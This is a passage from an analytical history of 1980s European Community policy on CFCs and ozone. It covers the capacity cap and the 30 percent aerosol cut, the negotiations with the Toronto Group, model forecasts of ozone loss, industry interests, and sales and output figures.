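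A more frightening possibility was what the Commission called the "chlorine catastrophe". Nitrogen compounds in the stratosphere normally bind some of the chlorine in forms that do not destroy ozone. If chlorine became about as plentiful as active nitrogen, there would be too little nitrogen to bind it, and each further tonne of CFCs would do much more damage. Watson said that if methane and nitrous oxide stayed constant, the models predicted losses above 10 percent once chlorine reached 15 to 20 parts per billion. If those gases kept increasing, CFCs would have to grow by more than 3 percent a year for a sustained period to reach that point. American officials saw this danger as a reason for immediate cuts, while the Europeans saw it as a reason for a permanent ceiling, since their projection showed that an aerosol ban would not stop output from growing.

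Another expert at the October meeting objected that the low forecasts relied heavily on continued growth in methane, for which scientists had only six or seven years of data.

### The chemical industry's model runs

In January 1985 an observer from the European Council of Chemical Manufacturers' Federations (CEFIC) presented computer simulations of the rival policies. G. Brasseur and A. De Rudder, atmospheric scientists at a Belgian research institute, had run them on a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air and calculates its chemistry and temperature at each height. The simulations followed changes over time and included several gases at once.

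According to UNEP's summary, CEFIC concluded that the threat to ozone was distant, even with significant growth in CFCs. If growth did continue, CEFIC argued, an aerosol ban alone would not give long-term protection. It held that a capacity cap would contain the problem and that adding an aerosol ban would achieve little more.

The summary contains no figures, but the two scientists later published a fuller set of model runs that tested the same policies. Brasseur and De Rudder wrote *The potential impact on atmospheric ozone and temperature of increasing trace gas concentrations* (1987) for the Commission, which paid for part of the work, as did NASA. They started the model in 1910 with historical emissions and ran it to 2100 under 15 scenarios. In the scenarios below, demand for CFC-11 and CFC-12 grows by 3 percent a year, CFC-113 grows faster for a time, and carbon dioxide, methane and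 nitrous oxide continue to increase. The losses are relative to 1940.

| Policy from the mid-1980s | Predicted loss of total ozone |
|---|---|
| Aerosol ban, no cap | Below 2% until 2015, then 10% in 2060 and 30% in 2080 |
| Cap at 1.5 times 1984 output | At most 4.2%, between 2070 and 2080 |
| Cap at 2 times 1984 output | At most 5.2% |
| Cap at 1.5 times output and aerosol ban | Less than 1 percentage point better than the same cap alone in 2100 |

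These results agree with what CEFIC had told the negotiators. The first two rows differ greatly, but much of the difference comes from the design of the scenarios. The cap stays in force for more than a century. In the ban scenario, governments prohibit CFC aerosols in 1985 and then do nothing else, while emissions of the two gases climb to nearly 17 million tonnes a year by 2100, about 25 times the starting level. The Toronto Group had presented its plan as a first step that governments would review, so a fairer test would have included an aerosol ban followed by a later limit on total output.

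The runs also show that the cap appeared safe largely because methane and the other gases were increasing. With those gases increasing and CFC-113 left out, a cap at 1.5 times output kept the loss to 2.8 percent at most. When Brasseur and De Rudder held the other gases at their 1940 levels, the same cap allowed a loss of 9 percent by 2100. They did not present the second scenario as a forecast, but they warned that extrapolating methane's growth for a century severely limited the first.

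Other uncertainties were nearly as large. When the scientists used another team's method to calculate heating and cooling in the model, the maximum ozone loss under the cap fell from 4.2 to 1.8 percent. Raising the amount of active nitrogen from 17 to 25 parts per billion, closer to what satellites seemed to show, halved the effect of chlorine on ozone. Correcting most of the other known errors would also have lowered the predicted loss, and Brasseur and De Rudder believed that their results were upper limits, "assuming that no major reaction is missing in the chemical scheme". The scheme did lack the major reactions that take place on cloud particles and cause the Antarctic ozone hole.

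### A forecast that went back up

The Commission knew that the science was unsettled. Later in 1985 it put off a full re-examination of its CFC policy because a major international assessment would not be ready until the end of the year, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1985)644* (1985).

In February 1986 UNEP's ozone committee forecast the effect of CFC emissions doubling about every 25 years, or growing by roughly 3 percent a year. It predicted an ozone loss of 10 percent over 70 years and a rapid increase after that, according to UNEP's *Executive Summary of the Assessment of Ozone Layer Modification* (1986). The previous forecast, made sixteen months earlier, was 3.5 percent for nearly the same growth and period.

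A world cap would still have looked fairly good under the new estimates. The committee expected an ozone loss of less than 3 percent over 70 years if emissions grew by less than 1.5 percent a year. If output had risen to 1.55 times its 1983 level and then stayed there, the total over those 70 years would have been lower than with steady growth of 1.5 percent a year. The revision therefore strengthened the argument for some limit on total output, but did not by itself show that the European ceiling was too high.

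It did show that no one should have relied much on the word "safely". The ozone loss forecast for constant emissions had fallen by more than two thirds in five years, and the loss forecast for growing emissions had then nearly tripled in less than two. By the rules of thumb in UNEP's 1979 assessment, even a 3 percent global loss would mean about 6 percent more UV-B in the middle latitudes and 12 percent more cases of the more common, less dangerous skin cancers among light-skinned people. The committee also expected losses near the poles to be about four times those at the equator.

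The headroom was riskier because governments could not have corrected a mistake quickly. Brasseur and De Rudder modelled an end to all man-made emissions of CFCs and similar chlorine compounds after 1984. In their model, the ozone layer kept thinning for another eight years and did not return to its 1985 level until 2025.

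## The case against the capacity cap

The Toronto Group wanted countries to cut their use of CFCs within a few years, starting with spray cans. Five countries sponsored its draft in October 1984, and by January 1985 the Canadian expert was speaking for six. The sixth was probably Switzerland. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay on the negotiations, lists it among the early supporters of a worldwide aerosol ban.

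Each country would have chosen one of four options, with deadlines counted from the day the protocol took effect for that country. According to the text in UNEP's report of the January meeting, a country choosing the first option would have had to cut aerosol use by 80 percent within four years, with half of that cut made within two. The other three options also had four-year deadlines. They were a ban on inessential aerosols, a 70 percent cut in aerosol use combined with a capacity cap, and a 20 percent cut in total use, in whichever products the country chose.

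Countries would have measured these cuts from their year of highest use. Europe still had large cuts to make on that basis, as the sales figures in the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985) show. The table covers CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113 and CFC-114, because the Toronto Group's draft was not limited to the first two, and uses 1976 as the peak year.

| Option | Limit for the Community (tonnes a year) | Use in 1984 (tonnes) | Cut needed from 1984 |
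|---|---|---|---|
| 80% off aerosol use | 36,400 | 120,000 | 70% |
| 70% off aerosol use, and a capacity cap | 54,600 | 120,000 | 54% |
| 20% off total use | 209,300 | 256,400 | 18% |

(There are no Community totals before 1976. If the true peak came earlier and was higher, the cuts would have been somewhat smaller.)

The four options were not equivalent for the Community, although the Canadian expert called them approximately so. The first would have removed about 83,500 tonnes a year and the fourth about 47,100, a cut the Community could have achieved by reducing aerosols alone by 39 percent. But the fourth option would also have limited total use from then on, so any growth in refrigeration and foam would have required cuts in other uses.

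The group started with aerosols because of cost. Canada's expert said the alternatives to CFCs in refrigeration and foam were expensive, whereas effective substitutes in spray cans cost less than CFCs. The American expert added that fears about flammable propellants had proved unwarranted. At the October meeting, one expert used an American study of these savings to argue against having a protocol at all, since companies would switch anyway if it saved them money. Others replied that markets did not work so automatically. Some also thought an 80 percent cut in four years was too fast, but one expert said his country had moved faster without harm.

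### Damage before the cap had any effect

The most serious objection was that the cap was too high. The American expert told the January meeting that CFCs could do permanent harm to the ozone layer long before the limit restrained production. The Community's producers made 322,209 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1984, so their output could rise by 49 percent before it reached the limit of 480,000 tonnes.

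He also worried that by the time output reached the limit, much of the growth would have gone into refrigerators, insulation and other products for which substitutes were scarce. Governments would then have to make larger cuts than if they had started earlier, and make them in more essential uses.

The Community's expert conceded that the ceiling was higher than current output, but argued that it was too low to permit a catastrophe and that governments could curtail some uses in an orderly way if they ever had to. His argument relied on forecasts that output would have to grow sevenfold to cause even a 3.5 percent loss of ozone.

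The Americans did not accept total ozone as the only measure of damage. Even models that predicted little change in the total showed ozone decreasing high in the stratosphere and increasing lower down, which could affect the climate. There was already some evidence of the high-altitude decrease. R. T. Watson had told the October meeting that ozone at heights of 32 to 40 kilometres fell by a statistically significant amount between 1970 and 1980, much as the models predicted, while total ozone showed no trend. He cautioned that both the measurements and the calculations were uncertain.

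The Community's expert answered that a cap would limit this redistribution better than aerosol cuts, because the cuts would leave other uses free to grow. That may be right for the middle of the next century if governments cut only aerosol use. But the American complaint was about the years before the cap had any effect.

Even people close to the negotiations could mistake the cap for a stricter limit. A background paper on the treaty by UNEP's staff described the Community's policy as an agreement "not to increase production" of the two gases, but the Community had agreed only not to increase production capacity. The Council of the European Communities later described the 1980 and 1982 Decisions as controls "of limited effect" in the preamble to *Council Regulation (EEC) No 594/91* (1991).

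### No immediate control

Several experts at the October meeting, whom UNEP's report does not name, said that a capacity cap was not a remedy for the risk from current use and production unless it could help to protect the ozone layer within five years. In January, Canada's expert made the same complaint on behalf of the six countries, saying that the cap offered no immediate control.

The Commission's own estimate that European output might reach the limit by 2000 counted against the capacity cap. The Community replied that the cap was only the long-term part of its policy, and that the short-term part was the reduction in CFC aerosols and measures to limit losses from refrigeration, foam and solvents.

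European industry had already made the aerosol cut that the Community's draft required. In 1984, sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for spray cans were 35 percent below their 1976 level, and the draft required a reduction of only 30 percent. Companies could have sold another 9,200 tonnes a year for aerosols and still complied. The draft might have forced quick reductions in countries that had done nothing about spray cans, but in the Community it offered only codes of practice and cooperation on technology.

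The five-year test was a little harsh. A limit that prevents growth in ten years' time can be worth having, particularly if companies believe in it and plan accordingly. The stronger argument for early cuts was that governments could reverse them. If scientists later found that CFCs were harmless, a country could allow them in aerosols again, though companies would have to convert some filling lines twice, whereas a country that waited could not recover the gas it had released if CFCs proved harmful. The American expert made roughly this case when he said that the four options would "buy time" for research.

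The Community favoured a limit on supply partly because rising prices would make the cheapest substitutions happen first. If the Canadian expert was right about costs, those substitutions were in spray cans, so a binding limit would have cut CFC use in aerosols much as the Toronto Group wanted. But a third of production capacity was idle, so the cap created no shortage to raise prices.

### How to choose the level

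Canada's expert also asked how anyone could determine an appropriate level for the cap. Governments would have to decide how much ozone loss was acceptable, and the two sides had not agreed on this. He said a loss of just 2.5 percent could cause 5 million more cases of skin cancer a year and 10,000 deaths.

The figure of 5 million extra cases is almost certainly wrong, at least as an annual number. The rule of thumb in UNEP's 1979 assessment implies that a 2.5 percent loss of ozone would cause about 10 percent more of the common skin cancers among light-skinned people. An extra 5 million cases a year would require 50 million a year to begin with, which is implausible. He may have meant a total over several decades. But he was right that small percentages could still mean many sick people, and the Community's case depended on treating a loss of a few percent as tolerable.

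The Community's expert gave the meeting the 1982 definition of capacity, which was a good guide to measuring capacity but not to choosing the level of the cap. In practice, the cap was whatever capacity the ten companies had built by 26 March 1980. The Commission later argued that the resulting ceiling of 480,000 tonnes was safe, but nobody had derived it from a safe amount of chlorine.

The Toronto Group had not done this for its own percentages either. It presented them as a first step that governments would need to review as research continued, so the exact numbers mattered less. The Community's ceiling was much harder to defend as a first step because it required no reduction from anyone.

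### Trade and unequal shares

The American expert objected that the Community's draft did not restrict imports or exports and would therefore probably fail to limit global emissions. In October, other experts had asked what would stop companies from moving production to countries without a cap. The Community's main answer was that trade would not matter once every country applied the same rules.

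However, worldwide agreement was a long way off. Several experts at the October meeting saw no need for any protocol, and one thought the science was too weak to justify singling out CFCs. The Toronto Group's draft also didn't solve the trade problem. It restricted exports of spray cans containing CFCs, but not exports of the chemicals themselves, which others could then put into cans or refrigerators.

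One expert also pointed out in October that a capacity cap would discriminate against countries whose production was already close to capacity. Suppose two countries can each make 100,000 tonnes a year, but the first makes 65,000 tonnes and the second 95,000. Under a freeze on capacity, the first can increase its output by 54 percent and the second by only 5 percent, although the second has wasted less money on idle equipment. UNEP's reports record no direct reply to this objection.

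Kurosawa and Imazeki (1986) spoke for the Japanese CFC and aerosol trade associations at a workshop in Washington. In *Economy of the reduction measures which have been proposed*, they complained that a capacity cap would deny producers business opportunities and the chance to reduce their plants' costs. A paper for the same workshop, UNEP (1986), concluded that a cap might impose economic costs unless governments introduced marketable permits. The second country in the example could then buy permits from the first to add capacity. This would let production take place wherever it was cheapest, but it would also pay the first country for having overbuilt.

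The inequality was greatest for countries with no CFC plants. One expert said a mandatory cap would force developing countries to import CFCs from existing producers. Canada's expert warned in January of "a significant transfer of funds" from developing countries to producers in the developed world. Others feared that the cap would give current manufacturers a monopoly and lead developing countries to stay out of the protocol.

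The Community's position changed between the two meetings. In October, its expert said that countries without production capacity might need special arrangements but that he could not yet suggest any. He denied that the cap guaranteed anyone's market share, arguing that the Community was encouraging CFC-free substitutes. By January, the Community had added its exemption for uses that developing countries considered vital.

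The exemption dealt with much of the complaint, but it would have left world capacity without a fixed ceiling. Each developing country would judge for itself what was vital, and refrigeration would surely have qualified, so a country could have built as much CFC plant as its refrigerators needed. The Toronto Group faced the same difficulty, because cuts measured from past use are of little help to a country that has barely begun to use CFCs. When one expert proposed a similar exemption for the group's draft, nobody opposed it in principle.

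### Did the cap protect European producers?

A stronger charge is that the Community chose the cap to help its chemical companies. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, made this charge to a US Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005). He said that the Community had relied largely on "self-serving data and contentions" from a few companies, including ICI, Hoechst and the French producer Atochem, and that European industry mainly wanted to preserve its market dominance and put off the cost of switching to alternatives. Company executives often served on official delegations, and the Americans once came across an official Community instruction on Atochem's letterhead.

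That letterhead shows that a producer had a hand in drafting the Community's position. But Benedick places it in the protocol negotiations, which began in December 1986, so it is weaker evidence about what ministers wanted in 1980, or even in 1985. Benedick was also a party to the dispute. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official who negotiated alongside him, recalled bad blood between Benedick and the head of the Commission's environment department. In an oral history from ADST, an American archive of interviews with diplomats, Reinstein described the talks as a "quasi-trade negotiation" and said that he sometimes had chemical industry representatives sitting behind him to help with technical questions.

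The Community openly considered economic interests. The European Commission (1981) wrote that its policy so far had sought a balance between preventive action and "the impact on industry and employment of reducing the use of CFCs". This documents a motive for going slowly on spray cans, where most of the jobs were. We can only infer from what a capacity cap would do that anyone wanted one in order to keep idle plant available for exports.

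The inference is weak for the 1980 Decision. The Council restricted only European companies, which would have been freer to export without a cap. A freeze might have protected the ten existing producers from new European rivals, but few companies would have wanted to enter a market with so much spare capacity.

The proposal for a worldwide cap is more suspicious. Foreign companies would have lost the right to expand, while European ones could have raised output by half with their existing plants. In a growing market, importing countries would have had few other suppliers. The Community's own figures for CFC-11 and CFC-12 show how much its producers stood to gain.

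| Year | Output (tonnes) | Sales in the Community (tonnes) | Exports (tonnes) | Exports as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 326,433 | 244,019 | 83,578 | 25.6% |
| 1980 | 295,718 | 216,828 | 79,361 | 26.8% |
| 1982 | 288,979 | 206,762 | 81,999 | 28.4% |
| 1983 | 310,193 | 216,420 | 91,229 | 29.4% |
| 1984 | 322,209 | 217,729 | 103,420 | 32.1% |

Exports rose by 24 percent between 1976 and 1984, while sales inside the Community fell by 11 percent. The true rise was probably a little larger, because sales to Greece counted as exports before 1981 and as home sales afterwards. By 1984 producers exported nearly a third of their output, and had enough unused capacity to export about two and a half times as much. They had an obvious interest in a rule that let them keep this capacity.

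Between 1976 and 1982, annual sales in the Community fell by 37,257 tonnes. Exports also fell slightly and companies produced less, so they do not seem to have simply shipped their unwanted aerosol propellant abroad. The whole increase in exports came in 1983 and 1984, when world demand was also recovering, and it accounted for nearly two thirds of the recovery in output. Producers therefore had more exports to protect by 1985 than when the Council adopted the cap, but the figures cannot show that this is why the Community wanted to extend it.

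It is also unclear how much European companies gained from American restraint. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put US producers' loss from the American aerosol ban at an estimated 20 percent of the global market. The Community's share of world output changed much less, from 41 percent in 1976 to about 43 percent in 1986, on British industry estimates that a minister gave to Parliament (Hansard 1987, which records 440,000 tonnes for the Community and 300,000 for the United States). Even that small rise may not be real, because the later figure covers more CFCs and includes Spain and Portugal, which joined in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe note that producers built plants near large markets because CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price. When American consumers gave up CFC aerosols, American producers lost much of a home market that European companies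 had never supplied.

American producers had unused capacity as well. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, overcapacity in the United States after the aerosol market collapsed kept prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. A worldwide freeze on capacity would have left these companies some room to grow too, though probably less by the mid-1980s, when other uses had made up for the lost aerosol sales. Those most likely to lose were newer producers, countries whose plants were running near capacity, and countries that had no plants.

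Reinstein himself was suspicious of a later European proposal to limit production without limiting consumption. He said that Europe exported about 40 percent of its output, so the proposal would have given its producers "a lock on the global market". (The share was 32 percent in 1984.) Suppose Europe makes 100 tonnes, uses 60 and exports 40, and a treaty then limits its production to 60. European customers can still buy all they need, while foreign customers get nothing and may have no right to start production themselves. A capacity cap would work the same way, but only once it was binding and governments had begun to lower it. In 1985 that prospect was much more distant than the cap's immediate advantage to European companies, which did not have to change anything.

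Commercial interest probably helps explain why the Community liked this policy and resisted stricter ones. The documents do not support the stronger claim that ministers designed the cap to capture export markets.

### The countercharge

The Americans and their allies were also recommending what they had already done. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had acted against CFC aerosols by the end of the 1970s, and the Toronto Group's draft would have had other countries do the same. The American expert openly listed rewarding governments for past action as one of the draft's advantages.

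The Community's expert complained in January that the four options were still essentially an aerosol ban and required no effort from their sponsors to limit production. The European Commission's *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985), the February paper defending the cap, added that the plan was "commercially inequitable" because countries choosing different options would gain different advantages.

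Much of this criticism was fair. The first two options left all non-aerosol uses free to grow, and the third limited them only through its own capacity cap. Only the fourth set a ceiling on total use, and no country had to choose it. Even under that ceiling, the Community could have eliminated CFC aerosols entirely and still increased its other uses by 53 percent from their 1984 level.

The United States had also become less ambitious. In 1980 Barbara Blum had announced that the country would propose holding its CFC output at the 1979 level, and the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed extending regulation beyond aerosols. The Reagan administration had little sympathy for the agency's idea, and in the early 1980s scientists lowered their forecasts of ozone loss. By 1984 the government was sponsoring a draft that American industry could satisfy without cutting back on air conditioners.

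Militello (2019) argues similarly in *The Battle of Montreal* that the Reagan administration used the later Montreal Protocol to impose on the world a level of protection that the United States already had. Commercial interest explains the American position in 1984 and 1985 less well. DuPont, the largest American producer, had helped organise a lobby against further regulation and had stopped funding its research on alternative chemicals. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, dates DuPont's break with the rest of the industry to 1986, when the company came out in favour of international limits. Many observers then suspected that it wanted to create a market for substitutes and capture it. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support also depended on assurances that the treaty would give European producers no competitive advantage.

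The American and European positions were about equally self-serving, but they would have had different effects. American aerosol bans had already eliminated a large use of CFCs, and similar bans elsewhere would have reduced use further. A capacity cap like Europe's would have had no effect until producers in some country had used up their spare capacity.

### Disagreement inside the Community

The member states were less united than the Community's draft suggests. At the October meeting, the Dutch expert submitted his own proposal for the article on control measures, alongside those of the Toronto Group and the Community. The Netherlands was probably dissatisfied with the common position. It had long sounded more willing to act than some of its partners. In November 1980 its environment minister, Ginjaar, told a meeting of UNEP's ozone committee that a country producing both CFCs and spray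 cans could not ignore its responsibility, according to the minutes in UNEP (1980).

UNEP's report of the October meeting contains another possible sign of dissent. It attributes to an expert "speaking on behalf of EEC" the view that a capacity cap would eventually help, but that a protocol leading to immediate cuts in emissions would help sooner. This was the Toronto Group's argument, and it contradicts what the Community's expert had said a few paragraphs earlier. UNEP later issued a correction to the report, so the attribution may be a mistake and is weak evidence of dissent.

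By January the Community was united, at least in public. Its expert said he spoke for the member states, and the two alternatives that the working group sent to Vienna did not include the Dutch proposal. The capacity cap had little support outside the Community. UNEP's record mentions only one other expert who backed the Community's text, while several experts outside the group of sponsors preferred the four options.

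The Community's common position probably reflected some governments' wishes more than others'. The essay *Ozone Diplomacy* reports that when formal talks on the protocol opened in December 1986, the Community's position mirrored the views of Britain, France and Italy. It does not list West Germany, which had asked for a faster aerosol cut in 1978, or the Netherlands. Both countries had CFC plants, so having a domestic chemical industry was not enough to make a government defend the cap.

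## Whether the 30 percent aerosol cut changed anything

The Community as a whole met its aerosol target of 123,840 tonnes in 1981, when producers sold 116,139 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for spray cans. But sales had been falling since 1976, and most of the fall came before ministers agreed on the target.

The figures below come from the European Commission's 1982 progress report and, for the last three years, from annexes that the Commission (1985) sent to the Council.

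| Year | Sales for spray cans (tonnes) | Change from previous year (tonnes) | Fall since 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 176,914 | | |
| 1977 | 162,568 | −14,346 | 8.1% |
| 1978 | 150,424 | −12,144 | 15.0% |
| 1979 | 136,552 | −13,872 | 22.8% |
| 1980 | 126,442 | −10,110 | 28.5% |
| 1981 | 116,139 | −10,303 | 34.4% |
| 1982 | 111,712 | −4,427 | 36.9% |
| 1983 | 113,895 | +2,183 | 35.6% |
| 1984 | 114,657 | +762 | 35.2% |

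(Greece is in the totals only from 1981, so the original nine members cut slightly more than the table shows. Changes in the can fillers' stocks could also make their use of CFCs differ a little from these sales in any one year.)

### Sales before and after the Decision

To meet the target, the Community had to cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 53,074 tonnes. By the end of 1979 it had cut 40,362 tonnes, or 76 percent of that amount. The ministers agreed on the target only that December, when the year's sales were almost complete.

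Between 1976 and 1979, sales fell by an average of 13,454 tonnes a year. If they had kept falling at that rate, they would have been 123,098 tonnes in 1980, just under the target a year early, and 109,644 tonnes in 1981, 38 percent below the 1976 level. The actual cut by 1981 was 34.4 percent, so the decline slowed after the Council adopted the Decision.

A straight-line projection may predict too large a fall, because companies tend to replace CFCs in the easiest products first. Sales fell by an average of 8.3 percent a year between 1976 and 1979, and if they had continued to fall at that rate, they would have reached about 114,900 tonnes in 1981. Actual sales were only about 1,200 tonnes higher, and Greece could account for the difference, so by this projection the decline neither slowed nor sped up.

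The test does not prove that the Decision had no effect, because the decline might have been about to end without the Decision. The decline did end soon afterwards, and sales were slightly higher in 1984 than in 1982. If sales would otherwise have stayed at their 1979 level, the Decision prevented about 100,000 tonnes of sales by the end of 1984, or a third of one year's Community output. That estimate is generous because it credits the Decision with the whole fall after 1979.

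The time companies needed to convert their factories also suggests a smaller effect. In 1978 Kendall and colleagues thought three years' notice of a ban on most CFC aerosols would be a little too short for a smooth changeover. The Decision gave 21 months' notice of a 30 percent cut. The cut was easier than a ban, but companies had probably begun many of the conversions behind the 1980 and 1981 figures before the Council adopted the Decision.

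Choosing 1976 as the baseline may have made the target easier to meet. Companies in the Community filled 1,633 million spray cans in 1975 and a peak of 1,874 million in 1976. If CFC use rose in proportion, it was about 154,000 tonnes in 1975. A 30 percent cut from that level would have required sales to fall to about 108,000 tonnes, and they did not fall that far in any year up to 1984.

CFC use did not necessarily follow the number of cans, however. West German companies filled more cans in 1976 than in 1975, but CFC use in aerosols fell from 50,000 tonnes to 48,200, according to a table the government gave the Bundestag, the country's parliament. For West Germany, using 1976 as the baseline instead of 1975 made the target slightly harder to meet.

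### What reduced the sales

The European Commission wrote in June 1980 that the fall came from an "unquantifiable combination" of other propellants and changes in demand. But in its February 1985 paper for the treaty negotiators, the European Community (1985) attributed the worldwide fall in aerosol sales mainly to action by governments, including its own.

The earlier explanation fits the European figures better. Between 1976 and 1978 the number of cans fell by only 2 percent, while the CFC tonnage fell by 15 percent. The average can, counting those with no CFCs, held 94 grams of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1976 and 82 grams in 1978. Filling fewer cans therefore explains about 3,400 tonnes of the 26,490-tonne fall, and the rest came from using less CFC per can.

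Part of the fall in CFC use came from a change in what people bought. Personal products, which relied most on CFCs, fell from 58.7 percent of all cans to 54.2 percent, and companies filled about 9 percent fewer of them. If all the CFCs had gone into personal products, and the amount in each can had stayed the same, this would explain some 16,700 tonnes of the fall. The true figure could be lower, because household sprays also used some CFCs, or higher, because the decline was in hairsprays and deodorants, which had particularly high concentrations.

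It is unclear whether customers' worries about ozone caused this. In the United States, the number of cans filled fell by 26 percent between 1973 and 1977, and Kendall and colleagues attributed part of the drop to bad publicity about CFCs. They found no comparable drop in the Community. Europeans may have bought less hairspray because of the ozone theory, but changes in fashion or prices could have had the same effect.

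Companies were also replacing CFCs, mainly with propane and butane. At the prices Kendall and colleagues reported, these hydrocarbons cost about a third as much as CFCs by weight. They were also less than half as dense, so the saving by volume was even larger. But they had already been cheaper when CFCs were taking over the market, so price alone does not explain why companies began to switch in the late 1970s.

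Better technology probably contributed to the European decline. New valves made it possible to use mixtures of hydrocarbons and water in toiletries, where manufacturers had thought water unacceptable. By 1978 American companies had converted more than 80 percent of their aerosol filling to other propellants and systems, and many had European subsidiaries that could learn from them. Part of the decline in Europe may be a side effect of the American ban.

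The switch went much further in some countries than in others. The table compares the share of cans that used CFCs in 1976, as reported by the national aerosol associations, with 1979 estimates that the Commission got from a confidential industry source.

| Country | 1976 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 73% | 50% |
| Denmark | 76% | 55% |
| France | No data | 70% |
| West Germany | 84% | 67% |
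| Italy | 61% | 60% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 72% | 68% |

(Kendall and colleagues print a Dutch total of 61 percent for 1976, but their figures for individual Dutch products add up to 43 percent.)

Small differences between the two columns mean little because the sources differ, but the Dutch and Belgian changes are too large to dismiss. Britain's figure barely changed. Ministers gave Parliament similar figures for the cans on sale or in use there, about 70 percent in July 1975 (Hansard, 1975) and less than two thirds in April 1978 (Hansard, 1978).

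Even so, British companies could have cut their CFC use substantially. Many fillers preferred to change gradually by blending CFCs with hydrocarbons, and a can containing a blend presumably still counted as a CFC can. CFCs made up an average of 68 percent of the weight of hairsprays and deodorants in six member states, so there was a lot to replace.

Community labelling rules gave companies a reason to keep some CFC in their aerosols. A can had to carry a flammability warning if more than 45 percent of its contents were flammable, and marketers thought the warning would hurt sales. The best non-flammable substitute, methylene chloride, could make up no more than 35 percent of a toiletry. Active ingredients took up another 5 percent, so the remaining 15 percent had to be something else non-flammable, such as a CFC. It was therefore easier to replace most of the CFC in a hairspray with hydrocarbons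 than to replace all of it, which may be one reason CFC sales levelled off after 1981.

### Whether companies acted early

The Decision could have reduced sales before it existed if companies expected it and prepared. Some toiletry companies told Kendall and colleagues in 1978 that they had developed hydrocarbon products "as an insurance against a possible CFC ban". These companies had not yet switched. They were not fully satisfied with the products' quality and did not want to sell them in competition with CFC products.

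This is also the best argument that a common target was useful. A company that hesitated to launch an inferior hairspray on its own had less to fear if its rivals also had to cut their use of CFCs. The argument would be stronger for a ban, since under a 30 percent cut some rivals could keep using CFCs.

The timing only slightly supports the idea that companies anticipated this particular target. Sales fell most in 1977, a year before West Germany asked the Council for a 30 percent cut. Companies may have feared some kind of regulation by then, because American regulators proposed their ban that May, and in August the European Commission noted that certain member states were contemplating measures of their own. In 1979, the first year after the West German request, sales fell by 9.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent in 1978. That difference amounts to about 2,600 tonnes and might have nothing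 to do with regulation.

Switzerland makes a useful comparison because it was outside the Community and had no law limiting CFCs in aerosols. Swiss companies used 5,913 tonnes of CFCs to fill cans in 1977 and 3,836 tonnes in 1980, according to government replies that UNEP published in 1982. That is a fall of 35 percent, while Community sales fell by 22 percent over the same period. The Swiss also filled 11 percent fewer cans, but most of the reduction came from using less CFC in each.

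Swiss industry thus made a large cut without a binding target, but under government pressure. Officials were urging companies to make voluntary reductions, and planned to restrict CFC aerosols to essential uses once a new environmental law was in force. The prospect of that restriction may have reduced CFC use in aerosols more than the Community's milder law did.

Companies do not seem to have met the European target by switching to CFCs that the Decision did not cover. Sales of CFC-113 and CFC-114 for spray cans were 5,198 tonnes in 1976 and 5,294 in 1984. Including them lowers the reduction over those eight years only from 35 to 34 percent.

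### Whether each country made its own cut

Each member state had to make the 30 percent cut itself, and the evidence for individual countries is thin.

Denmark told UNEP that it had already met the requirement, because its aerosol use had fallen by 48 percent, from 1,824 tonnes in 1976 to 952 in 1979. West Germany was close. Its use fell by 27 percent over the same period, from 48,200 tonnes to about 35,000. Measured from 1975, as its government had originally proposed, it had already made the full 30 percent cut. If the West German and Community figures are comparable, the other eight countries together had cut their use by only 21 percent by the end of 1979.

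Britain reported a cut of about 30 percent to UNEP, compared with about 35 percent for Europe as a whole. Because the British figure is rounded, it doesn't show whether Britain met the legal minimum of 30 percent. British companies may have stopped near 30 percent because the law required no more, in which case the target probably made some of them cut more than they otherwise would have. But the British government had thought a cut of that size possible before the Council agreed on the figure.

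The Netherlands very probably complied, given how few of its cans still used CFCs, and Luxembourg appears to have had no companies filling cans. The evidence has large gaps for France and Italy. Italian companies filled 207 million cans in 1978, down from 253 million in 1976, but the share using CFCs was about the same in 1979 as in 1976. French companies filled 412 million cans in 1978, about 10 percent fewer than in 1976. These figures are not enough to work out how much CFC either country used in 1981.

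One country could have fallen far short of a 30 percent cut without this showing in the Community total. If a country that used 30,000 tonnes in 1976 had cut this by only 10 percent, to 27,000 tonnes, the Community would still have reached its actual 1981 total of 116,139 tonnes as long as the other countries had cut their use by an average of 39 percent. Such an uneven result is possible, since Denmark had already cut its use by 48 percent two years before the deadline, but there is no direct evidence that any country failed. Greece said it followed Community rules but supplied no figures.

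Annual figures for each country would also help show whether the Decision caused any of the reduction. Denmark had no further legal duty to cut after 1979, while countries well short of 30 percent had two years to catch up. If those countries had cut faster in 1980 and 1981 while countries like Denmark continued at the same pace, the target would be a likely cause. If cuts had slowed everywhere at once, changes in demand or the growing difficulty of replacing CFCs would be better explanations. The Community total is consistent with either pattern, because faster cuts in some countries could have offset slower ones in others.

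Separating the target's effect from that of other national policies would also require the number of cans of each type and the dates on which governments reached agreements with their industries. In November 1988 a British minister told Parliament that even basic tonnages for CFC production and use were not given separately for any member state (Hansard 1988).

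## Whether the capacity cap ever limited output

The capacity cap is easier to judge than the aerosol cut because the main test requires only Community totals. If the cap had limited output, production should have come close to 480,000 tonnes a year, but it never did in the years with published figures. The table uses the totals that the European Commission sent to the Council in 1985 and a 1986 figure from Hansard.

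| Year | Output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 (tonnes) | Room under the cap (tonnes) | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 295,718 | 184,282 | 62% |
| 1981 | 300,144 | 179,856 | 60% |
| 1982 | 288,979 | 191,021 | 66% |
| 1983 | 310,193 | 169,807 | 55% |
| 1984 | 322,209 | 157,791 | 49% |
| 1986 | 372,000 | 108,000 | 29% |

(One web copy of the European Commission's table reverses 1983 and 1984 for output and total sales. The scanned original has them in the right order: its 1983 sales for spray cans, refrigeration, foam and other uses add up to its 1983 total of 216,420 tonnes.)

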